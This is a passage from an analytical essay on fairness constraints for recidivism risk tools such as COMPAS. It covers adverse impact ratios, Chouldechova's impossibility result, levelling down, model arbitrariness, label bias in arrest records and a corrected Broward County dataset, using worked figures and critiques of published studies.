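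Incomplete records have the opposite effect. In the COMPAS data, Wang and colleagues deleted 10 per cent of the feature values for white defendants and 10, 50 or 70 per cent of those for Black defendants, then filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As they deleted more of the Black defendants' data, the highest achievable accuracy fell and the reweighting method's results got worse. The constraint required similar error rates in both groups, so poor records for one group reduced the accuracy possible for everyone. An agency could have avoided that loss by keeping better records, but not by changing the training method.

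## What meeting the ratio leaves open about fairness

Meeting a bound on the adverse impact ratio, even with the smallest possible loss of accuracy, does not show that a model treats defendants fairly, because the ratio depends on how many low-risk labels each group receives, not on which members receive them. Raising COMPAS's ratio from 0.63 to 0.80 takes 406 new low-risk labels for Black defendants, whichever of them receive the labels. If all 406 go to people who had no new arrest, the share of Black non-recidivists flagged as high risk falls from 45 to 22 per cent, and overall accuracy rises from 65.1 to 71.7 per cent. If they all go to people who did have a new arrest, the share of Black non-recidivists flagged stays at 45 per cent, the share of Black recidivists labelled low risk rises from 28 to 49 per cent, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5 per cent. Nobody can aim for either extreme,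 since the arrests come later, but real models fall somewhere between them.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

ProPublica's case against COMPAS rested on error rates. Northpointe replied by citing predictive value, the share of flagged people who go on to have a new arrest. In ProPublica's counts, it is 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, so a high-risk label indicates a similar likelihood of a new arrest in both groups. Both sides' numbers were right, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides, because the base rates of rearrest differ between the groups.

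Her proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false-positive rate and FNR the false-negative rate. The tool correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and the wrong ones all fall on the non-recidivists, who make up 1 − p of the group. Therefore

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

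For white defendants in Broward County, this gives a false-positive rate of 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235, and for Black defendants 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448. If both groups had the same predictive value and false-negative rate, the difference in the first factor alone would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Chouldechova left demographic parity out of her analysis because she found it hard to motivate for recidivism, but similar algebra covers it. If the tool flags a share h of a group, then

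1 − FNR = h · PPV / p and FPR = h · (1 − PPV) / (1 − p).

Suppose a developer leaves COMPAS's labels for white defendants alone and cuts the share of Black defendants flagged to the same 34.8 per cent, so that the ratio is 1. The developer can then match the white group on one of the other three measures, but not on two:

| Group | Predictive value | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
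| White defendants | 59% | 23% | 48% |
| Black defendants, same predictive value | 59% | 29% | 60% |
| Black defendants, same false-positive rate | 67% | 23% | 54% |
| Black defendants, same false-negative rate | 77% | 16% | 48% |

The better the score identifies the riskiest Black defendants, the further down the table a developer can get. Relabelling people at random leaves the predictive value at 63 per cent, but keeping the flags on the people with the highest scores should raise it.

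A tool can have equal error rates in both groups and a ratio of 1 only if it flags recidivists and non-recidivists equally often, which is no better than guessing. A bound of 0.80 is much easier to meet. In Broward County, any tool with equal error rates in both groups has a ratio of at least 0.80, the value for a perfect predictor. For example, a tool with a false-positive rate of 32 per cent and a false-negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups has a ratio of 0.93. Its predictive values are 68 per cent for Black defendants and 57 per cent for white defendants, so a flag is more likely to be wrong for a white defendant.

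Chouldechova also calculated how error rates affect sentence lengths. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to the penalty, the average difference in penalty between Black and white non-recidivists is that amount times the difference in false-positive rates. If a high-risk COMPAS label added 12 months, Black non-recidivists would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white non-recidivists, and Black recidivists 2.4 months more than white recidivists. Reaching parity by relabeling randomly chosen Black defendants as low risk would cut the difference among non-recidivists to 0.4 months, but white recidivists would then serve 1.2 months more than Black recidivists.

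### The same ratio at any level

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that demographic parity requires equal rates across groups but allows any rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

Narla's study, which covers eight prediction tasks from recidivism to health care, shows how much the share of people flagged can change. Its consumer-lending model, described earlier, reached parity by flagging about 40 per cent of borrowers instead of under 4 per cent. Some of that rise may come from how Narla chose the thresholds, which changed at the same time as the constraint.

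Bounding the ratio of favourable labels between income groups would not have changed that model. Before the constraint, more than 96 per cent of borrowers in each group had the favourable label, so the ratio was already above 0.96. The ratio was still close to 1 after the constraint, when only about 60 per cent of borrowers had that label.

Farm lending showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The constraint moved the ratio of flagged shares between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04, close to parity. But the model went from flagging about 2 per cent of each type of business to flagging 16 to 19 per cent, although only 5 per cent defaulted. The largest gap between any two types of business grew from 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Across the study, the constraint widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had started below 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish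 a rule, but they are a reason to measure the disparity before trying to correct it.

Even when the overall rate of favourable labels hardly changes, a bound on the ratio can take favourable labels away from the better-off group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. They ran the example code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on income data, with a deeper decision tree than the guide uses. The method reached parity by raising women's rate of favourable predictions and lowering men's. They found the same pattern with IBM's fairness toolkit on credit data. The most accurate way to close a gap is usually to relabel the least certain cases in both groups, so the pattern is not a fault in either toolkit.

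The same thing would happen in Broward County. These estimates use the earlier assumption that each percentage point of risk around the threshold contains 1 per cent of each group:

| Bound (τ) | Whose labels may change | Black defendants moved to low risk | White defendants moved to high risk | Accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | Both groups | 207 | 165 | 0.4 points |
| 0.80 | Black defendants only | 406 | 0 | 0.7 points |
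| 1.00 | Both groups | 354 | 354 | 1.4 points |
| 1.00 | Black defendants only | 888 | 0 | 3.5 points |

At a ratio of 0.80, a developer can avoid flagging any more white defendants by giving up an extra 0.3 points of accuracy, which seems a small loss for sparing 165 people a high-risk label. At parity, the extra loss is about two points. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality constraint with a minimum rate for each group. For COMPAS, minimum low-risk rates of 52 per cent for Black defendants and 65 per cent for white defendants would produce a ratio of about 0.80 without levelling down.

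### Who gets the new label

Relabeling the people nearest the threshold reduces accuracy the least, and some of them are there because their records contain little useful information. Bounding the ratio is therefore more likely to change the label of a defendant with a short or patchy record than that of a defendant whose record clearly indicates high or low risk. The change may help or hurt the defendant, depending on their group.

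A group-blind model also relabels people whose features resemble those of the other group. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that if the features predict group membership too poorly, the method may close the gap by lowering or raising the rate for everyone, and no one can predict which.

For many people the label also depends on which records happened to be in the training sample. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this with what they call self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples give a person the same label. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and compared the labels. If B₀ models choose one label and B₁ the other, out of B in total, self-consistency is

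1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

The measure of agreement is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value below 0.7 means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority.

When Cooper and colleagues trained random forests on the COMPAS data, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was effectively 0.5, meaning that two forests trained on different samples were as likely to disagree about the defendant's label as to agree. If that share held for all 6,150 Broward defendants, two such forests would disagree about roughly 750 of these cases, well above the 406 labels needed to raise COMPAS's ratio to 0.80. These figures describe the forests, not the COMPAS score. Random forests built from small samples also vary more than simple models, so a logistic regression with a few features would probably give more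 consistent labels.

Self-consistency was almost identical across racial groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed that some people's predictions changed between versions of the model. Equal group rates do little to justify detaining someone who would be released under the next version.

Cooper and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote over many models and making no prediction when the models disagree too much about a person. With a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, simple voting over random forests would leave almost half of the COMPAS test defendants without a label. Averaging the models in batches before the vote reduces that share. A court would have to decide the unlabeled cases some other way. A ratio calculated only on the labeled defendants could look good while the disparity moves into the cases left to judges.

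Cooper and colleagues also found that most gaps in error rates on standard datasets nearly disappear when results are averaged over many models. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the false-positive rates of white and non-white defendants differed by only about 2 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the 18-point gap in Zafar and colleagues' unconstrained model, though the two experiments used different groups and features. A small gap in error rates also doesn't determine the adverse impact ratio, since a tool with equal error rates can have a ratio anywhere from 0.80 to 1 in Broward County.

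### The case for one threshold

Many researchers would object to a bound on the ratio even if it did not reduce accuracy, because it can require different standards for different people. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that it is often preferable to treat people with similar risks alike, whatever their group. Under this approach, a court would choose an acceptable level of risk and release everyone below it.

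*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of their paper, develops the argument with diabetes screening. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, they test 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans. To test 75 per cent of each group, they would need a threshold of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for white Americans. This would harm members of both groups and help nobody, because some Asian Americans would miss a test they need and some white Americans would have one they do not need.

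The example also shows why unequal rates are weak evidence of unequal treatment. A group's rate depends on how many of its members are far above or below the threshold, while discrimination concerns how the decision-maker treats people close to it. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. By this reasoning, COMPAS's ratio of 0.63 could arise even if every defendant faced the same standard.

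But the analogy with screening is imperfect. A patient wants the test only if the risk is high, so the best label for the patient is also the best label overall. A defendant wants the low-risk label whatever the risk. Detention harms one person to benefit others, and somebody has to decide how to distribute that harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the simple argument does not cover such cases. They prove that when a decision has several competing goals, the efficient policies may use a different threshold for each group, and that a policy with demographic parity can be among them.

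They still oppose parity as a general rule, because it can hurt the group it is meant to help. Their case study is a care programme with room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients. Choosing the patients most likely to have high medical costs enrols 205 Black patients. Demographic parity, which in these data coincides with equal false-negative rates, enrols only 113, because Black patients had greater needs on average. A floor on the adverse impact ratio would not have reduced their number, because Black patients were already about twice as likely as white patients to get a place. Only a two-sided bound, which also caps the ratio, would have reduced it.

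A single threshold is an equal standard only if a given score corresponds to the same risk for everyone. COMPAS does not take sex into account, and among people in Broward County with a score of 7, about 55 per cent of women and 65 per cent of men reoffended. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A single threshold therefore holds women to a stricter standard, and the ratio between Black and white defendants would not measure this difference. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would allow the model to use sex for this reason, although the law may forbid it.

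A score can also indicate the same level of risk in every group and still be used to discriminate. "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" describes a bank that judges applicants only by postcode and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are accurate on average for both groups, yet the bank turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. A low adverse impact ratio would be a useful warning here, whereas checking the scores against defaults would reveal no problem.

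### The case for proportional outcomes

The argument for one threshold assumes that the estimated risks are a fair basis for the decision, which many people who favour more proportional outcomes reject. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that accuracy is measured against recorded labels, which may reflect past injustice. Their example is a lender whose old records mark creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that correctly rated these applicants as creditworthy would be measured as less accurate. In their view, a trade-off curve drawn from such data would show a trade-off between fairness and past unfairness. Whether this objection applies to arrest data depends on how much policing distorts the records.

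They also question why researchers routinely speak of the "cost of fairness" but seldom of the cost of accuracy, a habit that puts the burden of justification on fairness. And they criticise counting only immediate effects, as in the estimate that full parity would raise violent crime in Broward County by 9 per cent. If detention makes later arrests more likely, a tool that leads courts to detain more Black defendants helps to produce the base rates that appear to justify it.

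Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group is a common proposal for improving accuracy and fairness together, but in their account it puts people whom the authorities already watch closely under more surveillance. This matters for recidivism tools because an agency may improve its records on Black defendants by gathering information that it does not gather on anyone else.

These objections weaken the claim that any loss of accuracy is a loss to society, but they do not show that 0.80 or 1 is the right ratio. Cooper and Abrams themselves reject strict equality as a definition of fairness, because repairing past disadvantage can require favouring a group beyond equal rates. If the labels are wrong, the size of the correction should depend on how wrong they are, which parity does not measure. If the penalty is unjust, the obvious remedy is to impose it on fewer people. A developer who reaches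 parity by flagging another 354 white defendants spreads the penalty more evenly but imposes it on more white people.

The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allow group-specific thresholds where a decision affects other people, and Cooper and Abrams do not treat equal rates as sufficient. They disagree mainly about how far to trust the recorded outcomes and whether a decision should try to repair earlier ones. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) traces much of the conflict between fairness measures to such assumptions about society, which are often incompatible and usually left unstated by researchers. Cooper and Abrams recommend stating the assumptions and then changing them to see whether the conclusion still holds. A developer could recompute how much accuracy a bound sacrifices under several assumptions about errors in the arrest data.

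### What to report with a ratio

Two models with the same adverse impact ratio can differ in almost everything else. The table below compares COMPAS's labels with two ways of reaching 0.80, choosing the people to relabel at random. Where a cell has two figures, the one for Black defendants comes first:

| Figure | COMPAS | 406 Black defendants moved to low risk | 337 white defendants moved to high risk |
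| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low-risk rate | 41% / 65% | 52% / 65% | 41% / 51% |
| Share of all defendants flagged | 49% | 43% | 55% |
| Predictive value | 63% / 59% | 63% / 59% | 63% / 51% |
| False-positive rate | 45% / 23% | 36% / 23% | 45% / 40% |
| False-negative rate | 28% / 48% | 41% / 48% | 28% / 38% |
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 63.4% | 62.8% |

The most important figures to add are the low-risk rates for Black and white defendants. A developer should report them for both the constrained and unconstrained models, to show whether the ratio rose because more Black defendants were labeled low-risk or because fewer white defendants were. The developer should also report how many people in each group had their label changed in each direction.

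Three further figures require the scores or extra training runs. The first is the rate of new arrests at each score, by race and by sex, which shows whether the same threshold corresponds to the same risk of rearrest in each group. The second is the share of people in each group whose label changes when the developer retrains the model on another sample, which shows how many decisions are close to arbitrary. Third, if the tool declines to label some people, the developer should report the share of each group left unlabeled and include the final decisions about those people in the ratio.

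The developer also has to say how the label will be used. Chouldechova notes that US federal probation officers use a risk score to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending. For a tool like that, "high risk" may be the favourable label, and a bound meant to protect Black defendants could reduce their access to help.

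## Rearrest as the measure of accuracy

All these experiments measure losses of accuracy and AUC in predicting recorded arrests. An arrest depends on what a person does and on whether the police notice and respond, so a model can score well partly by predicting police behaviour. If the police record one group's offences more often than the other's, some of the accuracy lost under a bound may have come from predicting police behaviour. Researchers use the term "label bias" for this kind of error in the recorded outcome.

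### When a bound corrects the records

Imagine 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who behave identically. In each group, 500 people have a 20 per cent chance of reoffending and 500 have a 60 per cent chance. The police arrest every Black reoffender but only 80 per cent of white reoffenders. In the records, the riskier white defendants therefore have a 48 per cent chance of rearrest. A model trained on these records labels every white defendant low risk and the riskier 500 Black defendants high risk, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.50. These are the results of raising it:

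| Change to the labels | Ratio | Accuracy against arrests | Accuracy against offences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| 375 white defendants moved to high risk | 0.80 | 68.3% | 68.8% |
| 500 white defendants moved to high risk | 1.00 | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| 300 Black defendants moved to low risk | 0.80 | 66.0% | 62.0% |

A developer who wants the most accurate model under a bound of 0.80 will choose the second row, because, measured by rearrest, moving a white defendant loses only 0.04 of a correct label, against 0.20 for a Black defendant. But each of those white defendants has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, so each move actually gains 0.20 of a correct label. Measured accuracy falls by 0.75 points, while true accuracy rises by 3.75 points.

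If the developer raises the white defendants' scores to their true risks, AUC also falls when measured on arrests, from 0.717 to 0.695, but stays at 0.708 when measured on actual offences. The apparent loss of 0.02 is as large as the losses in the COMPAS experiments.

The result depends on the kind of recording error. Suppose the police arrest 90 per cent of Black reoffenders and 70 per cent of white reoffenders, so that recorded risk is 54 per cent in the riskier half of Black defendants and 42 per cent in the riskier half of white defendants. The riskier Black defendants are now closer to the threshold, and the developer meets the bound by moving 300 of them to low risk. Measured accuracy falls from 70.0 to 68.8 per cent, and true accuracy falls from 65 to 62 per cent. The records still overstate the difference between the groups, but the developer has changed the labels of Black defendants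 when it was the riskier white defendants who were mislabelled. Moving Black defendants to low risk would be the right correction if the police had been arresting Black defendants who had not reoffended.

### The conditions for recovery

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a fairness constraint undoes this kind of damage. The analysis assumes that the two groups have the same true base rate, that the best possible classifier is wrong about the same share of each group, and that those errors fall at random. It also assumes that one group's records are correct, while in the other group some positive outcomes are missing or recorded as negative, also at random.

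Under these assumptions, a constraint called equal opportunity can recover the best classifier from the distorted data. It requires the model to flag the same share of recorded reoffenders in each group. Random omissions do not change that share, so a model that flags 70 per cent of all white reoffenders also flags about 70 per cent of those the police arrested.

To apply the theorem to missed arrests, let "positive" mean reoffending and let white defendants be the group with faulty records. Recovery then requires

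(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r·[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is the white share of the data, η is the best classifier's error rate and ν is the share of white reoffenders whom the police miss. (The theorem has a second inequality, which always holds in this case.) With r at 0.40 and η at 0.35, the constraint works as long as the police miss fewer than about 58 per cent of white reoffenders. That is a generous limit, but the theorem also assumes that the police catch every Black reoffender, which is certainly false. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to other data distributions, provided that the best classifier is itself fair and robust.

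Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity does not recover the best classifier. Their counterexample removes half the positive cases from one group, which changes the group's make-up, so the correct classifier no longer labels both groups positive at equal rates on the training data. That objection does not apply when everyone stays in the data and only the labels are wrong. The adverse impact ratio does not depend on recorded outcomes, so the correct classifier still has a ratio of 1, and parity recovers it exactly in the invented example.

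In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the idea by simulation, measuring fairness as a ratio of selection rates. They treated the rearrest labels in the COMPAS data as the truth, corrupted them to disadvantage one group, and trained models on the corrupted labels. They measured performance with F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and averaged it over ten random splits.

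In test data where both groups had equal true rates, the fairer models did worse on the corrupted labels and better on the true ones. When the test data kept the real difference between the groups, the fairer models at first did worse on the true labels too, and did better only once enough labels had been corrupted. The benefit of fairness therefore depends on how large the label bias is relative to any real difference in offending, and a developer cannot learn from a simulation which is larger in Broward County.

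Unrepresentative training data cause a different problem. When Wick and colleagues reduced the share of positive cases from one group in the training data, two standard fairness methods overcorrected, and their ratios rose above 1 on new people. A method that enforced equal rates on a separate, unlabelled sample avoided this, but it needs a sample without the same selection bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found that one of the two methods, which reweights the training data, does address selection bias but fails on label bias.

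Real datasets with both biased and unbiased labels are rare. *ABCFair* (2024) used one on school performance and found the same reversal: greater fairness lowered accuracy on the biased labels and raised it on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best conventional trade-offs did worse on the unbiased labels. None of these studies uses a comparable dataset of actual reoffending.

### A processing error in the Broward data

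The Broward file also contains an error that has nothing to do with policing. ProPublica collected arrests up to the end of March 2016, so only people whom the county had screened by about 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Matias Barenstein found, in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, that the reporters applied this cut-off to people with no new arrest but not to people who had one. The file therefore contains 998 rearrested people who should not be there. Removing them gives these figures:

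| Figure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Black defendants flagged who had a new arrest | 63% | 55% |
| White defendants flagged who had a new arrest | 59% | 49% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of labelling everybody low risk | 54.9% | 63.8% |

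The false-positive rates do not change, because the correction removes only people who had a new arrest. Their scores were similar to those of the other recidivists, so the false-negative rates and the AUC hardly change either, and ProPublica's finding of unequal error rates still holds.

COMPAS's accuracy looks much the same in the original and corrected files, but its advantage over labelling everybody low risk falls from about 10 percentage points to only 2. A bound on the adverse impact ratio that lowered accuracy by one point would remove half of the remaining advantage.

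The correction also reduces the accuracy lost in meeting some bounds. COMPAS's adverse impact ratio stays at about 0.63, and raising it to 0.80 still means moving roughly 360 Black defendants to low risk. If the developer picks them at random from those flagged, each change now loses about 0.10 correct labels on average, instead of 0.26. The total loss of accuracy falls from 1.7 to about 0.7 percentage points. Moving white defendants to high risk now loses more accuracy, because fewer of those labeled low risk had a new arrest.

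According to Barenstein, the faulty files are the ones other researchers use most often. Published accuracy losses on COMPAS may therefore be wrong even as estimates of how much less accurately a fairness method predicts arrests. The direction of the error depends on whose labels the method changed.

### COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that researchers should not treat such rearrest data as ground truth or use them as a generic benchmark. Besides the unequal follow-up, they note that the two-year window includes arrests after the original case closed, although a pretrial tool is meant to predict behaviour before trial. The police can rearrest only people who are free, so earlier detention decisions affect whose outcomes appear in the data. US courts also accept few reasons for pretrial detention, mainly preventing flight and violent crime,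 and "any new arrest" measures neither.

The inputs have similar problems. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, where the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. She recalled that three past arrests meant little for a Black man but were a bad sign in a white man. A model that gives prior arrests the same weight for everyone would then overstate Black defendants' risk. If the outcome labels contain the same distortion, testing the model on them will not reveal the mistake.

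Some researchers accept the criticism but still use the data for limited purposes. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method, and warns that the data lack reliable ground truth. That seems reasonable. Testing two methods on the same data can show which better predicts its labels, though not how either would affect crime or detention in a real court.

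### Is the cost overstated?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) challenge the idea that society must give something up for fairness. They argue that arrests are a racially biased measure of offending (a form of label bias), that models trained on them amplify the bias, and that a fairness constraint can correct it. A constrained model that predicts arrests less accurately than an unconstrained one may therefore predict offending just as well or better. In their view, the constraint does not reduce public safety as long as the correction is no larger than the bias in the arrests.

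Their evidence for amplification is a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 in the COMPAS data and 0.37 in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data. They compare both with the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. But according to a footnote, the ratios mean that Black people are 2.07 and 2.66 times as likely to be classified as high risk, so they are inverted ratios of high-risk rates, not the adverse impact ratio based on low-risk labels.

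The difference matters because the ratio of high-risk rates can fall when a model merely flags fewer people, as it did when ProPublica tried a higher COMPAS threshold. Suppose 41 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of other defendants are labelled high risk in the data, while the model flags 27 and 10 per cent. The high-risk ratio then worsens from 0.49 to 0.37, but the low-risk ratio improves from 0.74 to 0.81. This explanation cannot be ruled out from the two published ratios.

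The label is also a problem, because the main dataset of 60,789 records has no information on later arrests. According to the appendix, the classification tasks use COMPAS's own score, converted to high or low, as the outcome. The regression is therefore fitted to COMPAS's ratings, and the comparison cannot show that COMPAS exaggerates a disparity in arrests. ProPublica's counts are better evidence for that claim. White defendants were rearrested 0.77 times as often as Black defendants, but COMPAS labelled them high risk only 0.59 times as often.

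To measure how much accuracy models lose as they become fairer, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used Fairlearn's grid search to train a series of models with increasingly equal rates. Between the most accurate model and the most equal one, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 per cent for Black defendants (a relative fall of 30.9 per cent) and from 81.9 to 78.2 per cent for others (4.5 per cent). These figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's labels, so they do not show how much worse the models became at predicting arrests or offences.

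A separate table does use later arrests, from Barenstein's corrected data. It reports that false negatives fell and false positives rose, but the article defines the terms inconsistently. The main text says that "positive" means high risk, while the conclusion describes false negatives as low-risk people wrongly predicted to be high risk. The counts settle the question. Of the 1,244 people in the table, 803 are actual positives, or 64.5 per cent, which is close to the 63.8 per cent of the corrected file with no new arrest. "Positive" in this table must mean no new arrest, and a false positive is a rearrested person whom the model labelled low risk:

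| Outcome and label | Most accurate model | Most equal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new arrest, low risk | 713 | 800 |
| No new arrest, high risk | 90 | 3 |
| New arrest, low risk | 231 | 421 |
| New arrest, high risk | 210 | 20 |
| Total errors | 321 | 424 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Accuracy in predicting rearrest fell from 74.2 per cent in the first model to 65.9 per cent in the second. The second model reached near-parity by flagging 23 people instead of 300, and it classified only 17 more people correctly than labelling everyone low risk would. Much of this loss was avoidable. Moving about 136 randomly chosen Black defendants to low risk in the first model would reach parity with roughly 379 errors. Moving about 28 would reach a ratio of 0.80 and add around 12 errors, or one percentage point.

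The appendix contains a more favourable result that the article does not emphasise. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also constrained error rates and describe the outcome as equivalent, but errors rose only from 292 to 300 while the adverse impact ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.83. This result is a much better argument that people overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy, and it does not depend on any claim about biased arrests.

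On balance, the constrained model gave the low-risk label to 190 more people who had a new arrest and 87 more who did not, which made 103 extra errors. Label bias could fully explain this larger loss under parity only if about 52 of those 190 people, or 27 per cent, had not really reoffended. Offences that the police missed would not reduce the extra errors, because they would mean that some of the 87 had reoffended too. Most of the article's evidence concerns how readily the police arrest people of different races for similar conduct, and does not show that so many rearrests were unfounded.

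The argument is stronger if the court cares only about violent crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say it should. A person rearrested for possessing drugs would then be correctly labelled low risk. But this is a reason to give more people of every race the low-risk label, which a developer could do by raising the threshold without bounding the adverse impact ratio.

### How far arrests differ from offending

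If Black and white defendants in Broward County reoffended equally often and every arrest followed a real offence, the police would have to catch Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones to produce the corrected base rates of 43 and 30 per cent. That disparity is more plausible for some offences than for others.

Racial disparities in drug arrests are larger than differences in drug use would explain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite national survey data in which Black people made up an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users but 29 per cent of drug arrests, which makes Black users nearly three times as likely to be arrested as other users. They also cite findings that Black and white people use marijuana at similar rates, but the police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. If drug arrests made up roughly a fifth of white rearrests, a threefold disparity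 in those arrests alone could produce the whole racial gap in rearrest rates in Broward County. This is a rough calculation from national figures, which a developer could improve by counting drug rearrests separately.

There is some evidence of unequal treatment beyond drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis that consistently found the police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. They also cite a study of people who offended together for an estimate that the police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person for an offence.

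The case is weaker for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai contrast high arrest rates among Black people with lower conviction rates, citing a table in which 39 per cent of people convicted of violent felonies were Black. That is still about three times the Black share of the US population. They also rely on research that finds no racial difference in violent offending after adjusting for poverty and neighbourhood conditions. This research helps explain why rates differ, but a risk tool's accuracy depends on how often people reoffend in the conditions they actually live in.

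People who think the bias in arrest data is small for serious offences usually argue that victims report many violent crimes themselves, so the police have less freedom to choose whom to pursue than they do with drug possession. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only violent arrests when they estimated the effect of parity on public safety, so the evidence about drug arrests does not apply directly to their 9 per cent figure. Bao and colleagues argue that even violent arrests are not a neutral measure, citing Fogliato and colleagues, who found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent offence varies with its circumstances, including race. That finding means violent arrests cannot be treated as an accurate record of violent offending, but it does not by itself establish how large the error is.

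Another defence comes from Skeem and Lowenkamp's study of the federal probation tool. They attributed 66 per cent of the racial difference in scores to criminal history, which they did not consider a proxy for race, and thought bias unlikely. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that past policing shapes criminal history as well. That is a fair point, but their own estimate of bias has a related weakness. They report that Black people receive scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than otherwise similar people, yet the variables listed in their appendix include neither prior arrests nor current charges. Some of that difference may come from criminal records that the analysis did not account for.

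Using violent arrests as the label would better match what courts want to know, but these arrests are relatively rare, which makes a model harder to train and its losses harder to measure. Bao and colleagues mention that researchers in other fields have supplemented arrest records with self-reported offending to capture more of the crime those records miss.

Even modest label errors can change how much accuracy is lost by bounding the adverse impact ratio. In the corrected Broward file, moving randomly chosen Black defendants from high to low risk until the ratio reaches 0.80 lowers accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. If 9 per cent of the rearrests among those defendants followed no real offence, the loss would be zero. If instead 10 per cent of those without a new arrest had reoffended undetected, the loss would nearly double, to 1.3 points.
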